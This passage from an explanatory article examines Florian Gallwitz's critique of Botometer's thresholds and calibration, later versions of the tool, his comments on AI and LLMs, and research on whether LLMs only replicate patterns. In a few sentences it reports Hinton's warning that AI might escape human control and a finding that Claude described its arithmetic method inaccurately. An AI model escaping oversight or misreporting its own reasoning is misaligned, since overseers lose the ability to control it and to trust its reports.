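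This largely concedes Gallwitz and Kreil's point about thresholds. Comparing distributions avoids the threshold, but it assumes that Botometer errs equally often in both groups. Botometer flagged 10.5% of NASA-related accounts and 35.9% of accounts belonging to staff at the German news agency dpa, yet nobody would infer that the dpa accounts are more automated.

The developers' other answer is calibration. A raw score is not a probability, so since version 3 Botometer has also given a "complete automation probability", which takes into account how common bots are. Yang and colleagues give the example of a raw score of 0.96, which corresponds to a probability of 90%. But the calculation has to assume what share of accounts are bots, and Yang, Varol and colleagues say that version 3 used 15%. At that share, the odds that a random account is a bot are 15 to 85, and the evidence has to multiply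 them by 51 to reach a probability of 90%. If only one account in a thousand is a bot, the same evidence gives odds of 51 to 999, or a probability of about 5%.

The 15% is the upper end of a 2017 estimate. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that it came from an earlier version of Botometer and that the results had not been verified by hand. Users can therefore interpret a calibrated score correctly only if the developers are right about how common bots are, which Gallwitz disputes.

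Some researchers who used Botometer took precautions. Pew Research Center's *The most accurate Botometer threshold for classifying bot accounts is below 0.5* describes a check against hand-labelled accounts, after which Pew settled on a threshold of 0.43. The French study *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* inspected all 272 of its accounts that scored above 0.4 and excluded none, citing the risk of false positives. Both studies followed good practice, but their checks don't validate earlier studies that published unchecked counts.

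### What the inspection could have missed

Human inspectors make mistakes too, and can mistake a well-disguised bot for a person. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, cites an experiment in which hundreds of experienced social media users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Gallwitz and Kreil were more thorough than these users, but were committed to a view before they started. They published their lists with a comment on each account, so others can check their verdicts.

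Their inspection of 230 flagged accounts in the two samples would be informative even if they had been no better than those volunteers at recognising bots. If 10% of the accounts had been disguised bots, and they had had a 24% chance of recognising each one, the chance of finding none would have been about 0.4%. At 5%, it would have been about 6%. So it is hard to maintain that a large share of the flagged accounts were bots. For many accounts in the vaccine sample, they also had positive evidence against this, because they had found a real person with a job and an employer.

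Finding no bots among 109 accounts does not establish that the "best guess" of zero is correct. Even if the inspectors never err, the result is compatible with a true share of up to about 2.7%, or more than 7,000 of the 270,572 flagged followers. Gallwitz and Kreil also did not inspect any accounts that Botometer had rated as human, although their own tests had shown that it missed many known bots.

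The inspection also could not cover the eleven missing accounts in the vaccine sample. Twitter may have suspended some of them for automation, in which case the inspection missed bots it was meant to find. Even if all eleven were malicious bots, they would make up 8% of the 132 accounts, and 88% would still be people.

The choice of studies also limits the test. Only one team shared its list, and a team that shares its data may be more careful than the rest, so other studies could have had even more false positives, or fewer if their topic attracted more bots. For the party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil examined accounts from their own repetition of the study, and Botometer's behaviour had evidently changed since the original. They showed convincingly that an unchecked Botometer count is not evidence of social bots, but not that every study based on it had found only people.

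Examining accounts one by one can also miss coordination between them. In August 2023 the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* described more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts and replied to one another, mostly to promote dubious cryptocurrency and news sites. Programs for detecting LLM text could not distinguish these accounts from human ones, but their coordination revealed them. The case came after Gallwitz and Kreil's test and does not make the earlier bot counts reliable, since Botometer scored accounts individually.

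### Botometer since Twitter closed its data

Botometer depended on fresh data that Twitter gave researchers for free. In 2023, under Elon Musk, the company ended free access. The tool came back in 2024 as an archive called Botometer X. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Botometer X Python API*, it returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* adds that users can have new scores calculated if they supply the data themselves.

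The archived scores come from BotometerLite, a simpler model that uses only the information in an account's profile. The developers built it for speed and recommended the full version wherever possible. Some users seem not to have noticed the change. *Unmasking Superspreaders* (2026), a study of conspiracy theories on X, uses Botometer X to identify "bot spreaders". It describes the tool as using more than 1,000 features, including language and the timing of posts, and calls Botometer "well-validated".

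*When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) studies how the public used Botometer, drawing on 5,710 labels that visitors to its website gave to accounts they had looked up. The visitors called 62% of the accounts human, 23% bots and 16% a mixture, although people typically looked up accounts that they found suspicious. These figures don't measure Botometer's accuracy, because visitors may have been most likely to respond when they disagreed with a score.

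In October 2026 the Observatory on Social Media released Botometer Blue for the network Bluesky. It calculates a bot score from profile data, much as the Twitter tool did, and a "slop score" for how closely an account's recent posts resemble the output of AI-powered bots. The observatory's *New OSoMe tools* (2026) describes both scores as signals of automation, not "a definitive classification".

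## What he has said about AI, large language models and extinction

### The 2021 thread on Twitter's moderation

In June 2021, when the men's European football championship began, Gallwitz posted a thread about Twitter's automated moderation. The system penalised using a monkey emoji with football hashtags, presumably because trolls use that emoji to abuse Black players. Gallwitz tested this himself, as he had done with Botometer. He also advised his readers to laugh at anyone who unironically calls available technology "AI".

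The example supports the joke. A filter that reacts to an emoji and a hashtag can't tell an insult from a zoo's good-luck message to the local team, but people who hear that an "AI" made the decision may credit the filter with judgment it doesn't have.

The remark is weaker as a claim about the term "artificial intelligence", which computer scientists have used since the 1950s for a field that includes pattern recognition. By that usage, Gallwitz's own speech recognisers were AI. His advice makes sense only if "AI" means something closer to human understanding. Even in that sense, Twitter's filter was a poor example of the technology of the day. OpenAI had been offering its language model GPT-3 to selected developers for a year, and it could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, although it also made elementary mistakes.

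### The warnings of 2023

Public warnings about AI followed within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On 29 March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a group of prominent computer scientists called for a six-month pause in a letter described in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023). The Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* specifies that the pause would apply to training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, quoted in Graphic News' *Techvrees dat AI leidt tot uitsterven van de mens*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The same month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that AI might become more intelligent than people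 and escape their control.

The Science Media Center lists Gallwitz as a contributor to "Risiken aktueller KI-Forschung" (risks of current AI research), a collection of expert statements. Its profile of another contributor, Frank Hutter, dates the collection to 3 April 2023, five days after the pause letter, and files it under ethics, language models and general AI. The timing suggests that the letter prompted the collection.

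He had also contributed to a collection on a chip that "allegedly" opened the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. This was probably the Tianjic chip, which a team led from Tsinghua University presented in *Nature* in 2019 as a step towards AGI. The sceptical "allegedly" is in the headline, so it may be an editor's word rather than his. Titles and dates are not enough to establish his views on AGI, the pause letter, the extinction statement or Hinton's warnings.

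The 2021 joke doesn't show what he thinks about warnings of extinction either. Someone can find the products on sale ridiculous and still worry about what laboratories will build in twenty years, or find them useful and think talk of extinction absurd.

### The 2024 talk in Munich

Gallwitz addressed LLMs directly at the Pirate Security Conference, held in Munich on 17 and 18 February 2024. Germany's Pirate Party, a small party concerned mainly with digital rights, organises this meeting around the time of the much larger Munich Security Conference. His talk was titled *Are Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Simply Tools That Replicate Patterns?* According to the announcement, he would survey different perspectives and recent research on this question and on whether LLMs can instead "learn and understand the world like humans do". The announcement does not give his answer. He would also discuss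 what LLMs might mean for security and the spread of false information. This was a natural topic for him, since part of his case against social bots had been that no program could hold a convincing political conversation.

*Reviewing the Pirate Security Conference* (2024), by the organisers, Pirate Parties International, briefly reports his claim that the LLMs of companies such as OpenAI and Google can handle various tasks effectively. A caption under his photograph describes him as "making positive claims for the value of AI". The wording in both places is the organisers', and it shows that he thought the models useful. This is quite different from his advice of 2021, but the technology had changed a great deal in between, so he could have held both views without changing his standards.

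The audience disagreed with him. According to the review, participants pointed to the models' limitations, especially in programming and in making ethical decisions. The objection about programming is much weaker now that programmers routinely hand whole tasks to LLMs. The one about ethical decisions is harder to settle by observing what the models can do, because a sensible answer to a moral dilemma doesn't establish whether anyone should let a model make the decision, or who is responsible if it goes wrong.

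Usefulness also doesn't answer the question in his title. A pocket calculator handles various tasks effectively, and nobody thinks that it understands them.

### Do LLMs only replicate patterns?

"Replicating patterns" can mean at least two things. The cruder charge is that an LLM stores passages and repeats them, which it sometimes does. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that one of Meta's models had memorised the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. The subtler charge is that an LLM writes new sentences, but only from statistics about which words tend to appear together. The n-gram models of Gallwitz's early career worked this way. They could assign a high probability to "trains to Frankfurt" without containing anything that represented a train or a city.

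The opposing view is that a network trained on enormous amounts of text will predict the text better if it represents some of what the text is about and uses those representations in its calculations. Researchers can partly test this by examining and altering a network's internal activity while it runs.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the internal steps of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a substitute network that imitates these steps with "features", components that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin", an answer that word statistics alone might produce, since the two cities often appear in the same texts. Before it answered, features for Texas became active, although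 the sentence never mentions Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". It had evidently worked out the state and used it to find the capital.

They found something similar in verse. When the model had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for the word "rabbit" became active before it had written any of the second line, which then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". So although an LLM produces text one piece at a time, it can choose a word well in advance and build a sentence towards it, which an n-gram model cannot do.

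Along with the route through Texas, the researchers found a direct link from Dallas to Austin, which is the sort of association the sceptics have in mind. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough size of the sum, separately worked out the last digit, and combined the two to get 95. But when the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schoolbooks teach. That explanation seems to have come from texts about how people add, not from the calculation the model had made. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples show that some answers rest on more than word association, but they don't show how many.

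A second experiment shows how a network can predict well and still miss the principle behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, on simulated orbits until it could predict the planets' future positions accurately. A physicist would make those predictions from Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies as

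F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything equivalent, the researchers trained it a little further, this time to state the forces. That should have been easy if it was already using the law. Its forces were badly wrong, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got nonsense, and different nonsense for different samples of solar systems. The network had apparently picked up rules of thumb that were good enough for orbits and useless for anything else.

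This network had seen only coordinates and no text, so the result does not show that ChatGPT has no grasp of gravity. But it does undermine any argument that infers understanding from good performance alone. If Gallwitz argued in Munich that LLMs understand because they handle tasks effectively, he needed further support, such as evidence about how the models work internally or how they perform on tasks unlike those in their training.

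Some mathematical problems are tasks of that kind. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, and computers checked some of the proofs step by step. A model cannot copy a proof that nobody has written, so the cruder charge is false as a general account of what LLMs do. The subtler one is also hard to defend if it means that LLMs, like n-gram models, only track which words usually go together. A single wrong step makes a long proof fail, and a program that worked that way would soon make one.

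The models no doubt recombine methods from the mathematical literature, as a sceptic can still object, but mathematicians do too, so "replicating patterns" doesn't distinguish the models from them. The results leave more room for doubt about the announcement's other phrase, "like humans do". An AI system can make far more attempts at a problem than a person could, and a proof checker will reject the failures. Success under those conditions is weaker evidence about how a model handles politics or ethics, where no program can check each step of an argument.
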